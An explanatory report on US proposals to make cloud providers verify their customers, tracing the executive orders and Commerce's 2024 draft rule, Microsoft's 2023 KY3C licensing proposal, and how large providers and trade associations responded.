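# Large cloud providers and know-your-customer rules: what they support, what it costs and who gains

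## What is customer verification for cloud computing, and where does US law stand?

Customer verification for cloud computing is a proposed requirement that companies renting out computing power verify who their customers are. The idea and its usual name, know your customer (KYC), come from banking, where the law requires banks to check the identity of anyone who opens an account. US officials first considered it as a measure against foreign hackers who rent American servers to attack American targets. Since 2023 they have also considered it for artificial intelligence, because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent. The US Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024, but nearly three years later it has not become law.

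### Renting computing power

A cloud provider owns data centers, which are buildings full of servers, and sells the use of them over the internet. In the most basic form of the business, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage or networks and installs any software it chooses, including the operating system, while the provider maintains the machines. In software as a service, such as web-based email, the customer uses finished software and can do only what that software allows. Platform as a service lies between the two and gives the customer a ready-made environment in which to build applications. An IaaS customer has far more freedom and can use the same rented server to host an online shop, break into other computer systems or help train an AI model.

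Three companies receive most of the world's cloud spending. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of their shares for the third quarter of 2026: 26 percent for Amazon Web Services (AWS), 19 percent for Microsoft and 16 percent for Google Cloud. These are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centers at the largest scale. Their combined share of 61 percent was one point lower than a year earlier. Google gained three points and AWS lost three, but the ranking stayed the same. Oracle, which some analysts count as a hyperscaler, and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4 percent each. The whole market was $168 billion for the quarter, up 55 percent from a year earlier.

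Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, one of the best known, had 2 percent of the market in the same quarter, and Nebius was just outside the top 20. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than a billion dollars of quarterly cloud revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, which covers the third quarter of 2025. Synergy also reported that revenue from renting out graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, was growing by over 200 percent a year at that time. Its chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. All these market shares are a rough guide to which companies a rule for IaaS would cover, since Synergy also counts platform services and privately hosted clouds.

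To open a self-service cloud account, a person fills in a web form, enters a means of payment and can have a server running minutes later without speaking to anyone. Companies and others told the Commerce Department in 2021 that providers collect no uniform set of data at sign-up but normally ask for an email address and a payment method, according to the draft rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that also runs export controls. A firm that wants thousands of AI chips for several months will usually negotiate a contract instead, and the provider's sales, legal and credit staff learn a good deal about it before any machine starts. A duty to identify customers would probably change self-service sign-up more than contract negotiations.

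Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it out to others. The provider knows the reseller but may know nothing about the person who uses the capacity.

### From banks to data centers

For know-your-customer (KYC) checks, bank staff collect a new customer's name, address and other details and compare them with documents or databases. They also judge how much risk the customer brings, since a pensioner's savings account needs less attention than a shell company with owners in several countries. They then watch the account for activity that does not fit what they know about its holder, and report suspicious activity to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed to such duties in other industries when it announced its cloud proposal. Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick also made the comparison in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer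 & Other Requirements*, describing the proposed duties as "akin to those found in the financial industry" and potentially burdensome.

Banks' identity checks carry over well to cloud computing. A cloud provider can ask for a name and check a passport or company registration about as easily as a bank can, and it can sort customers by risk. It also has useful records of customers' payments, the network addresses they log in from, and how many machines they use, of what kind and for how long.

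Monitoring is harder to transfer from banks to cloud providers. A bank can watch for suspicious payments because they pass through its own books. An IaaS provider often does not know what its machines are computing, because the customer controls the operating system, the storage and the applications. A month's rental of several thousand AI chips is easy to spot on a bill, but the bill does not show whether the chips trained a language model or simulated the weather. To find out, the provider has to ask the customer, infer the answer from patterns of use, or inspect the work itself, which many customers would not accept.

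### Two executive orders and a draft

The legal history begins on April 1, 2015, when President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. President Trump built on that declaration with Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records about them.

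According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, attackers rent US servers, use them to steal data or probe critical infrastructure, and then move quickly to other rented servers. By the time investigators serve legal papers, it is too late to trace them. Some attackers rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are, and without those records a court order can obtain little. The 2021 order also contains two "special measures" that allow the Secretary to prohibit or restrict accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or accounts held from an entire foreign jurisdiction where such use is common.

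Commerce asked the public for advice on September 24, 2021 and received 21 comments. Respondents generally supported identity checks, though most expected substantial costs, and some thought practiced attackers would get past any check. Others warned that the threat of special measures would send foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Several wanted a risk-based approach, in which each provider fits its checks to its own products and customers, and Commerce adopted it. Commerce also accepted the argument that a foreign subsidiary of a US provider should not count as a US provider.

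More than two years passed before a draft appeared, and by then concerns had expanded to include AI. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It called for US cloud providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that might be able to help with cyberattacks. Providers were also to make sure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers. Commerce combined the instructions from both orders in the proposed rule it published on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29.

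### What providers would have to do

The 2024 proposed rule centers on the customer identification program, a written procedure that every US provider of IaaS would have to create, follow and show to Commerce for inspection. Commerce defined IaaS broadly to include free trials, both whole machines and virtual slices of one, and services in which the provider manages part of the system for the customer. The definition also covers content delivery networks (which serve web pages from machines close to the reader), proxy services (which relay other people's traffic) and services that translate domain names into network addresses, but not companies that only register domain names. US resellers count as providers too, but a reseller could adopt its supplier's program if the supplier agreed.

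**Identifying all customers.** Every prospective customer, American or foreign, would supply a name, address, email address, telephone number, and the means and source of payment. The provider would also record the IP addresses used to access or administer the account. Americans would have to supply this information too because the provider needs it to tell who is foreign, though Commerce asked whether the information would be enough for that. Commerce left out national identity numbers, which it considered too burdensome to verify and unnecessary for this purpose.

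**Verifying foreign customers and owners.** Providers would have to check the details only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If a Canadian held 30 percent of the shares in a Delaware company that rents servers, the provider would have to verify the Canadian even though the company is American. Providers could use documents, other evidence or both, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the person is. Each program would have to set out what happens when verification fails, including when the provider would refuse or close an account and how a legitimate customer could fix the problem. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was last used or closed.

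**Foreign resellers.** Commerce would regulate foreign resellers through their US providers, which could do business only with resellers that ran identification programs to the same standard. If Commerce asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have ten calendar days to produce it. If the provider had evidence of malicious activity or evidence that a reseller had no working program, it would have to report the malicious activity, close the accounts involved and end the relationship with the reseller within 30 days.

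Each year, providers would review and update their programs to keep up with new products and threats, and certify to Commerce that they had done so. The certificate would state how many times the provider had failed to verify a foreign customer in the previous calendar year, and how each case ended.

**Reporting foreign AI training.** According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would file a report when it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model of the kind described in Order 14110. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Commerce did not set the model size that would trigger a report, but it planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including a threshold for the computation used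 in training.

The provider's limited view of its customers' work matters most for this last duty. Commerce defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials could infer knowledge from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look. It was much less clear how hard a provider would have to look, and Commerce asked for suggestions on which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model.

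Compared with bank practice, the draft sets out detailed duties on identity but few on surveillance. Commerce asked whether providers should have to report signs of malicious use to the government, as banks do with suspicious transactions, but did not propose a general duty. Violations could bring civil or criminal liability under the emergency powers statute, with criminal penalties mainly for knowing violations. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of a final rule, and a provider could be exempt from the identification duties if the department accepted its program for deterring abuse.

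### The proposal's status in December 2026

None of these duties is in force. Public records contain neither a final rule nor a notice that Commerce has withdrawn the proposal. In its entry *Cybersecurity Regulation in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the status as "processing consultation", the stage that began when comments closed in April 2024.

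The rule also does not appear to be a priority. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three main actions planned for the Bureau, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. A 2026 summary of the department's wider agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists no rule on identifying cloud customers as active, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the absence is only suggestive. An earlier list, in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), includes an entry on cloud computing products and services. However, the entry's title places it in a separate program, under which Commerce can block Americans from buying technology from suppliers that foreign adversaries control.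 The 2024 proposed rule instead covers foreigners who rent computing from American providers.

Commerce's published plans give no reason to be confident that a final rule will come, but some companies that sell compliance products write as if one were certain. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, for instance, refers to "the final rule, when published".

The legal basis has also narrowed. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Order 14110 but left Order 13984 in place. In a notice of March 24, 2026, he extended the cyber emergency for another year, listed Order 13984 among the steps taken to address it, and recorded the revocation of Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2026). Commerce can therefore still finish the part of the rule on identifying and verifying customers. The duty to report foreign AI training came from Order 14110 alone, so Commerce no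 longer has a presidential instruction to impose it. Commerce has also lost its explicit instruction to bind foreign resellers, but Order 13984 already calls for procedures to verify foreigners who sub-lease US computing services. A new executive order could restore what the revocation removed, since the emergency and the statute behind it both remain.

US export controls now restrict some rentals of AI chips. Since November 19, 2026, an interim final rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other listed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. US cloud providers still have no general duty to verify their customers.

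Large providers have had to take positions on a customer verification requirement that the US government has proposed but never imposed. Microsoft endorsed a version of it in 2023, under the name KY3C, before the Commerce Department had published its draft. A large provider might support such a rule for at least three reasons. It may believe that verification would protect the public by keeping criminals and hostile states away from powerful computers. It may already have compliance systems that do most of what the rule would require, so complying would add little cost. Or it may expect an advantage over smaller rivals, which would have to spread the cost of the same checks over far less revenue.

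## What did Microsoft propose in 2023?

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft proposed in its policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) that governments license the most powerful AI models and the data centers that run them. Under the plan, companies would have to know their cloud, their customers and their content, a set of duties Microsoft called KY3C. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote the paper's foreword. He also urged a system in the style of know-your-customer (KYC) rules in a speech that week, Insurance Journal (2023) reported.

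OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the best-known large AI model, ten weeks before the paper came out. The week before publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked a Senate panel to license the most capable models, and Microsoft endorsed his request.

KY3C takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper, mostly as part of a proposal for new AI law. Microsoft's other four proposals include wider use of federal guidelines on AI risk, more computing power for academic researchers, and "safety brakes", or emergency controls, for AI that runs power grids and other critical infrastructure.

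### Different rules for different layers

Microsoft divided AI technology into layers and proposed separate rules for each. Applications, such as chatbots or a bank's lending software, form the top layer, where Microsoft saw little need for new law. A bank may not discriminate by race when it grants mortgages, whether or not it uses AI, so regulators mostly need the staff and expertise to enforce existing laws.

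Microsoft wanted a new government agency to license a small number of powerful AI models at the frontier of the field. A developer would notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, and have outside experts test the model before release. To decide which models required a license, Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. It expected this measure to become less reliable as better algorithms achieved more with less computation, so it wanted to replace the threshold soon with a test of what a model can do.

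AI data centers are at the bottom, and their operators would need their own license. To get it, they would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly export control compliance. Microsoft compared this to how governments regulate telephone networks. Its main reason for licensing data centers as well as models was enforcement. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has them can easily send across a border. Data centers for the largest models need huge computing power, specialized chips and unusual engineering skill, which makes them "an effective control point".

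The paper is inconsistent about which data centers would need a license. In one passage Microsoft refers to data centers used for testing or deploying powerful models, but the paper's summary chart covers training and deployment. A cloud company that rents out chips only for training would need a license under the chart, but perhaps not under the other passage.

### Knowing the cloud, the customers and the content

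Under the duty to know the cloud, developers of powerful models would have to run them in licensed data centers. The customer would therefore check its supplier, which reverses the banking model Microsoft cited, where a bank checks its customers. The duty aims to keep valuable models off badly protected computers, whereas KYC rules aim to keep criminals from using a service. The licensed operator would have to defend the models against attack and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.

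The duty to know the customers is closer to banking. Microsoft gave two accounts of who would bear it. In the main text, the cloud operator would identify the customers who access a model, at least where the use is sensitive. In the foreword, the duty falls on whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the model developer, the application provider or the cloud operator. If a hospital used GPT-4 through a startup's application on Microsoft's cloud, the startup would have to identify the hospital under the foreword's version, while the main text would require Microsoft to do it, even though Microsoft might know only the startup. Microsoft acknowledged that it had not decided who should collect and keep the data.

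In either version, Microsoft's customer duty covers people who use a powerful model, whereas the Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule covers people who rent machines, whatever they run on them. Microsoft's duty would not cover foreign hackers who rent ordinary servers, who were the government's original concern. KY3C would therefore affect far fewer customers than the proposed rule.

Microsoft also suggested that customer checks could help the regulator enforce the licenses. In "one possible approach", any use of computing power large enough to suggest a major training run would be reported, presumably by the data center operator, and the regulator would investigate. A cloud provider's report might then expose a developer who tried to train a powerful model without a license. Microsoft did not say how much computing power would trigger a report. It also did not limit the idea to foreign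 customers, whereas the Commerce Department later limited its own reporting duty to them.

The duty to know the content means labeling video, audio and images that AI has produced or altered, so that the public can recognize them. Microsoft did not say who would have to apply the labels, though Smith later assigned the task to deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use. Microsoft was already planning to mark images from two of its own products with data about their origin, using a standard from a coalition it had founded with Adobe, the BBC and others. Labels may help against deception, but they are unrelated to who rents computing power.

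### What a license would do to cloud competition

Microsoft's plan would require a cloud provider to get a government license before it could host a powerful model. By contrast, the 2024 proposed rule would let any US provider stay in business as long as it ran a customer identification program.

An unlicensed cloud could still host websites, databases and ordinary AI models. It would lose developers of powerful models as customers, since they would have to use licensed data centers, and it would lose the income from running those models for users. It also could not host AI systems that control critical infrastructure, which Microsoft wanted to confine to licensed data centers so that the operator could shut them down if other controls failed. A hyperscaler could probably survive a delay in getting its license because it has many other sources of revenue, but a neocloud that depends on a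 few large developers could lose most of its income.

Microsoft addressed this concern by writing that developers would have several vendors to choose from, and that a developer could build or run its own cloud if it met the same standards. It also wrote that AI for critical infrastructure would not need "a hyperscale cloud provider such as Microsoft". A power company, for example, could build its own data center and apply for a license.

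These assurances have some value, since Microsoft did not ask for a rule that excluded smaller firms by definition. But they leave open whether smaller firms could afford to qualify. There would be "several vendors" even if only Amazon, Microsoft and Google obtained licenses. Building a private cloud is realistic for a company as rich as Meta, but hardly for a startup. The plan also contains no limit on fees, no deadline for the agency's decisions and no easier route for small operators. How much the plan would harm competition would depend on details Microsoft left to the government.

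The public still has a good reason to want some standard of this kind. If a model could help people carry out serious attacks, its owner should not keep it on poorly protected machines. Any security standard strict enough to matter will exclude some providers, and it may still be necessary even though large companies can meet it more easily.

### Microsoft's own interests

Microsoft had a large stake in all three layers when it made the proposal. It had invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use in developing its GPT models. According to Microsoft, the machine had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, and ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened in 2020. GPT-4 ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also sold other companies access to the model and used OpenAI's technology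 in its own products, including the Bing chatbot.

A licensing system would have restricted Microsoft too, since its data centers and any powerful models it developed would have needed licenses. But Microsoft could expect to meet the conditions, because it already had large data centers, security staff and nearly 350 people working on what it called responsible AI. Those 350 people reviewed how Microsoft used AI, not the identities of cloud customers, so their work is only partial evidence that existing systems would have made KY3C cheap for the company.

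Any commercial gain to Microsoft from a license rule would have come mainly at the expense of smaller clouds competing to host the next generation of AI developers, and of new developers competing with OpenAI. Microsoft already hosted GPT-4, so it did not need the rule to keep other clouds from taking that business. Amazon and Google could probably have met the same standards, so the rule would not have given Microsoft much of an advantage over them.

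Critics of AI licensing argued in 2023 that it would entrench the leading companies, because a small company would face many of the same applications, tests and legal bills as a large one but have less revenue to pay for them. Microsoft's offer to share its specialist knowledge gave them another reason for suspicion. The offer included help in setting the threshold and conditions for a license, and a company in that position can steer the rules toward what it already does. But few people outside the leading developers had worked with models of this size, and an agency that ignored those developers might have written worse rules.

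The duty to know the cloud creates a particular problem for developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download and then cannot ensure that every copy runs in a licensed data center. If the agency listed such a model, its developer would probably have to break the rule or keep the model closed. That would have suited OpenAI and Microsoft, which offered GPT-4 only through their own services. Microsoft wrote that it did not want to regulate the wide range of less advanced models, and described "new and smaller" open models as important, but it did not explain how an open model above the threshold could comply.

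### The Senate hearing in September

Smith presented the proposal in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, had just published a framework for AI legislation. The framework would have created an independent oversight body and required companies to register and obtain licenses for "high risk" AI, according to GeekWire. Quartz (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to pass a law by the end of the year, but Congress did not enact the framework.

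Smith's written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), kept both KY3C and the license for data centers. He was still firm about the duty to know the cloud, writing that developers "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". He was more tentative about the duty to know customers, writing that it "might be appropriate" to make cloud operators identify the people who use a powerful model, at least in high-risk or sensitive cases. He added that model developers and operators of highly sensitive applications might need to do the same. This combined the two versions from May, but could also mean that several companies would have to check the same customer.

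Smith wrote that leading cloud companies already used technical clues and machine learning to find attackers, close their accounts and check new accounts for signs of fraud. This is a reason to think that the largest providers could adapt easily, and it supports the view that Microsoft was asking for something close to its existing practice. However, detecting suspicious behavior does not necessarily establish a customer's legal name, so the overlap with identity checks may be limited.

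He also recognized that customer checks could threaten privacy and freedom of expression, and proposed to limit the harm by confining the rules to the riskiest uses. But his testimony did not repeat the assurances to competitors that developers would have several vendors and could build their own clouds, or that operators of critical infrastructure could avoid the hyperscalers. He also left out the suggestion that data center operators report large uses of computing power, although developers might still have to announce large training runs. Smith referred the senators to the May paper for details, so these omissions do not prove that Microsoft had changed its mind.

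The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), the official record of the hearing, also contains Smith's spoken answers. He told the senators that licensing was "indispensable" in some high-risk situations, though it would not solve every problem, and compared it to the license needed to drive a car. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked how the industry could stop Chinese influence campaigns, Smith recommended KYC requirements so that a company would know who was abusing its systems and could stop them. He said Microsoft had also called for a duty to know the cloud, so that AI would run in secure data centers.

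Several people at the hearing raised the question of who would benefit. Hawley told the company representatives, "I have no doubt it's going to benefit your companies", and wanted to make sure Americans benefited too. He was talking about AI in general, and despite his suspicion of large technology companies, he had helped write a licensing framework. When he later asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, Smith answered that he was not asking for trust and that this was the purpose of a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed yet.

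William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, came closer to the charge about incumbents when he said that AI tools should be available to everyone and "not concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". He also disputed the idea that anyone could control AI by controlling its infrastructure, because software and methods were already public and developers abroad had alternatives to American technology. Smith, by contrast, had described the AI cloud as "a key control point". If Dally was right, a US license would improve safety less than Microsoft hoped, while American cloud companies would still bear the cost. Nvidia had a commercial interest in a wide market for chips, but Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing.

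Smith partly answered the charge in his written testimony. He proposed model licenses only for the most advanced systems and told Congress to consider the effect on open models and the need to protect innovation in them. This was an improvement on the May paper, but he did not propose an exemption for open models or a way for them to comply. He had no comparable answer about smaller cloud companies.

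### What happened to KY3C afterwards

Microsoft adapted the May paper for several other countries. The Indian edition of *Governing AI*, from the second half of 2023, repeats the provisions on KY3C and licensing almost word for word. It also keeps the statement that critical infrastructure would not need a hyperscaler and the promises about several vendors and private clouds. Its shorter foreword omits the passage that assigned the know-your-customer duty to whichever company had the direct customer relationship. The remaining text assigns this duty only to the cloud operator, although Microsoft still left open who should hold the customer data.

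The Japanese edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*, published in the autumn, also keeps the data center license, the know-your-customer duty and the suggestion about reporting large uses of computing power. Microsoft was therefore still promoting the full plan to governments at about the time Smith testified more cautiously in Washington. The difference in wording may reflect the audiences more than a change of policy.

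The British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*, which is undated but seems to come from late 2023 or early 2024, reduces KY3C to a short general passage. In it, Microsoft offers to help its own customers apply KYC principles. Microsoft called for "new regulations and licensing" for powerful models in the original, but only for new regulations in the corresponding sentence of the British edition. It may have changed the wording to suit the British government, which favored a lighter approach in which existing regulators would apply existing law to AI.

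The British edition still includes licensing in its chart of proposed rules, and it would require AI systems that control critical infrastructure to run in licensed data centers. Microsoft also recommended licenses for powerful models as part of a voluntary code for the G7 group of rich democracies, whose members would then write the code into national law.

| Part of the plan | Original paper, May 2023 | Smith's testimony, September 2023 | India and Japan, late 2023 | Britain, about early 2024 |
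|---|---|---|---|---|
| License for powerful models | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the chart and the proposed G7 code |
| License for AI data centers | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the chart and for critical infrastructure |
| Cloud operators identify customers in sensitive uses | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | General principle only |
| Reports of large uses of computing power | Suggested | Absent | Suggested | Absent |
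| Several vendors and the option of a private cloud | Yes | Absent | Yes | Absent |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft thus kept the full plan in some countries through 2023 and narrowed it in Britain, without openly abandoning KY3C or licensing. The British edition covers events only up to about early 2024, so it doesn't show whether Microsoft still supported either idea in 2025 or 2026. Microsoft's support for KY3C in 2023 also doesn't mean it supported the 2024 proposed rule, on which it commented separately. A company could consistently favor checks on the users of a few powerful models and oppose a duty to identify everyone who rents a server.

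## Did the large providers support the rules that governments drafted?

The large providers supported the aim of the US rule but opposed its main requirement. When the Commerce Department asked for comments in 2021 and 2024, they and their trade associations agreed that attackers abuse rented servers, but argued against a general duty to identify customers. They wanted Commerce to judge providers on how well they detect and stop abuse. Their most favorable statement about know-your-customer (KYC) duties concerned the much smaller group of customers who train the most capable AI models.

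The comments are in Commerce's docket DOC-2021-0007. The first round drew 21 comments in 2021 and the second drew 522 submissions in 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Some large providers filed under their own names, and trade associations also filed on behalf of all of them. An association's filing is weaker evidence of what any one company wanted, because it has to suit many members.

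### The first round, in 2021

Microsoft and Google Cloud both answered the 2021 request, which asked how to carry out Executive Order 13984. They wanted a risk-based approach and argued that their existing measures met the government's aim, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*. Microsoft worried about relying on providers to verify national identity when the attackers were so sophisticated.

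The trade associations made similar points. BSA, which represents business software companies, doubted that the benefits would exceed the costs. Friedman (2021) reported its argument that anyone skilled enough to launch attacks from American servers could also evade an identity check. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) supported the goal of the order but expected that the order would not fully achieve it, and warned that it would hurt American providers in the European Union.

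In these comments, Microsoft and Google cited their existing systems as a reason to oppose the rule. This complicates the idea that large providers favor customer checks because they already have the systems. Even a company with good defenses against abuse can face a large bill for verifying names.

Commerce accepted some of this criticism, including the case for a risk-based approach, but the large providers and their associations still opposed the draft it published in January 2024.

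### An advisory report that providers helped to write

In 2024 the associations relied heavily on a report from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of company executives that advises the president. The White House had asked the committee in December 2022 to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure and what companies were voluntarily doing about it. The draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that identity checks like those in Order 13984 "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse. The committee recommended that government and industry first agree on best practices, which Commerce could then use as grounds for exempting providers from the checks.

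The largest cloud companies took part in this work. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of the chip and software company Broadcom co-chaired the subcommittee that produced the report. Its leaders and members included five people from Amazon or its cloud division, two from Google, and one each from Microsoft and Oracle. Two officials from the government's cybersecurity agency were also members, and the subcommittee heard from the FBI and the Justice and Commerce Departments.

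When associations cited the report in support of their position, they were partly citing the work of their own members. The providers' involvement does not make the conclusion wrong, because they know more than almost anyone about abuse on their own networks. But the White House had told the committee to keep to a voluntary model led by the private sector, which made an endorsement of mandatory checks unlikely.

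The conclusion also applied to a stricter scheme than the one Commerce later proposed. The committee was judging a duty to collect and keep national identification information, which Commerce left out of its 2024 draft. Some of the committee's other objections still apply to that draft, including that a foreign attacker can easily pose as an American. The committee had little evidence about the size of the problem, and wrote that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the tradeoffs.

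### What Microsoft and Amazon told Commerce in 2024

Microsoft filed its comments on April 29, 2024, eleven months after proposing KY3C. It asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and to require providers to collect only the most useful data (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft therefore did not reject customer checks altogether.

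That position is compatible with KY3C, Microsoft's 2023 proposal, which would have affected far fewer customers than the draft rule. Microsoft would not have accepted bank-style checks across the cloud, and its proposal should not be read as support for them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) was more critical. It told Commerce that the rule would not achieve the government's security objectives and could undermine them. AWS argued that customers might move to foreign cloud companies or back to less secure machines on their own premises, and that providers would divert resources from more effective work against attackers. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) also reported that AWS had urged Commerce to clarify the draft.

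AWS has the largest share of the market, so it had an obvious commercial reason to worry about customers leaving. Its warning is plausible for customers who have a choice. For example, a German manufacturer that doesn't want to give its owners' details to an American company under an American security rule can find a European host. It is less clear how many customers would switch to avoid verification. That probably depends on how long verification takes and how many customers fail it by mistake.

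The 2024 evidence on Google, Oracle and IBM comes mainly from their associations. Google had stated its own view in 2021. Oracle's and IBM's positions are less clear, and either company may have disagreed with parts of what an association wrote.

### What the trade associations asked for

Eleven associations sent a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary on April 29, 2024, which CCIA (2024) published. The signers included the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). Amazon and Google belong to both CCIA and ITI, and Microsoft, Oracle and IBM belong to ITI. Another signer, SIIA, has nearly 400 members in software, publishing and cloud services (SIIA, 2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which mostly represents small and medium-sized firms, also signed, so the letter had support beyond the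 hyperscalers.

The eleven associations asked Commerce to put less weight on the customer identification program and more on the abuse-deterrence exemption, which would release a provider from customer identification if Commerce accepted its program against abuse. They argued that attackers would give false details, and that foreign customers might suspect American companies of gathering personal information for the police, which could damage trust and unsettle an agreement on data transfers between the United States and the European Union. They also claimed that NSTAC had recommended an abuse-deterrence program as the better option. This slightly overstates the committee's draft, in which a task force would first work out best practices that "could serve as the basis" for exemptions.

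They also wanted Commerce to move the duty to report foreign AI training to a separate rule. They wrote that providers do not readily have information about how their customers train AI. The reports might also conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that bars such companies from disclosing customer records without legal process. They suggested that if Commerce kept the duty, it should cover only customers from countries of concern.

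On the same day, CCIA filed its own *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, which also challenged Commerce's legal authority. The emergency powers statute behind the rule covers only dealings in which foreigners have an interest. But a provider can't tell who is foreign without collecting information from everyone, so the rule would also regulate dealings between Americans. CCIA argued that Congress had not authorized this. It also argued that covering services that mainly transmit content, such as content delivery networks, would breach the statute's exception for "informational materials."

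CCIA exaggerated one part of the burden when it wrote that providers would have to verify every customer's information. The draft required them to collect information from everyone but verify it only for foreign customers and owners. CCIA's underlying point was still fair, because a provider that accepts American addresses without checking them will miss any foreigner who gives a false one.

On privacy, CCIA noted that sixteen states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws and that European law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. It warned that foreign governments could copy the American rule and use it against journalists and dissidents. It also predicted, without giving figures, that providers would withdraw free security services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic, because they could not afford to check every user.

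CCIA argued that the government lacked the power to impose customer identification. If a court had agreed, much of the requirement would have been struck down for every provider, including the smallest hosts. A company that wanted the requirement as a barrier against smaller rivals would have had little reason to let its association make that argument.

BSA's response was more detailed and somewhat friendlier. The member list it attached included Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, but not AWS or Google. BSA (2024) wrote that know-your-customer requirements "can play an important role" in overseeing AI if they are aimed at the most capable models. It suggested that the reporting duty cover only foreign customers with access to a very large amount of computing power, for example 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's AI order. It admitted that such a threshold would catch some harmless uses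 and miss powerful smaller models, but considered it more objective than Commerce's definition.

BSA also wanted customers themselves to file any reports on AI training. Providers would then not have to guess what their machines are computing. But this would also remove the main advantage of involving providers, which is that their reports could expose customers who chose not to file. Microsoft's 2023 paper had suggested reports of large uses of computing power for roughly that purpose.

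For ordinary cloud customers, BSA proposed changes that would have weakened the draft considerably:

- Providers could open an account while they were still checking the customer's identity.
- They would keep records for at most 90 days after an account was last used or closed, instead of two years.
- They would notify Commerce only when their identification program changed significantly, with no annual certificate.
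- They would not have to collect the address from which a customer uses the service, or tell Commerce how many customers they have.
- They would not have to close a foreign reseller's account because the reseller seemed not to be making a good-faith effort against abuse.

Some of these changes are sensible. A multinational company may use the same cloud account from dozens of places, so a single address of use means little. The changes to access and records are harder to defend, because attackers move quickly from one rented server to the next. If customers got immediate access, an attacker could finish before the check was complete. If records were kept for only 90 days, an investigator who arrived in the fourth month could find nothing. BSA argued that stored personal data attracts thieves, and that a delay at sign-up would send customers to foreign providers that have no such rule.

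BSA, which represents Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, also told Commerce that checking ownership would probably go "far beyond existing company processes". It said staff would have to read documents in many languages and look up the owners of customers of every size. Lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate costs, but the statement still implies that BSA's members were not already doing most of this work.

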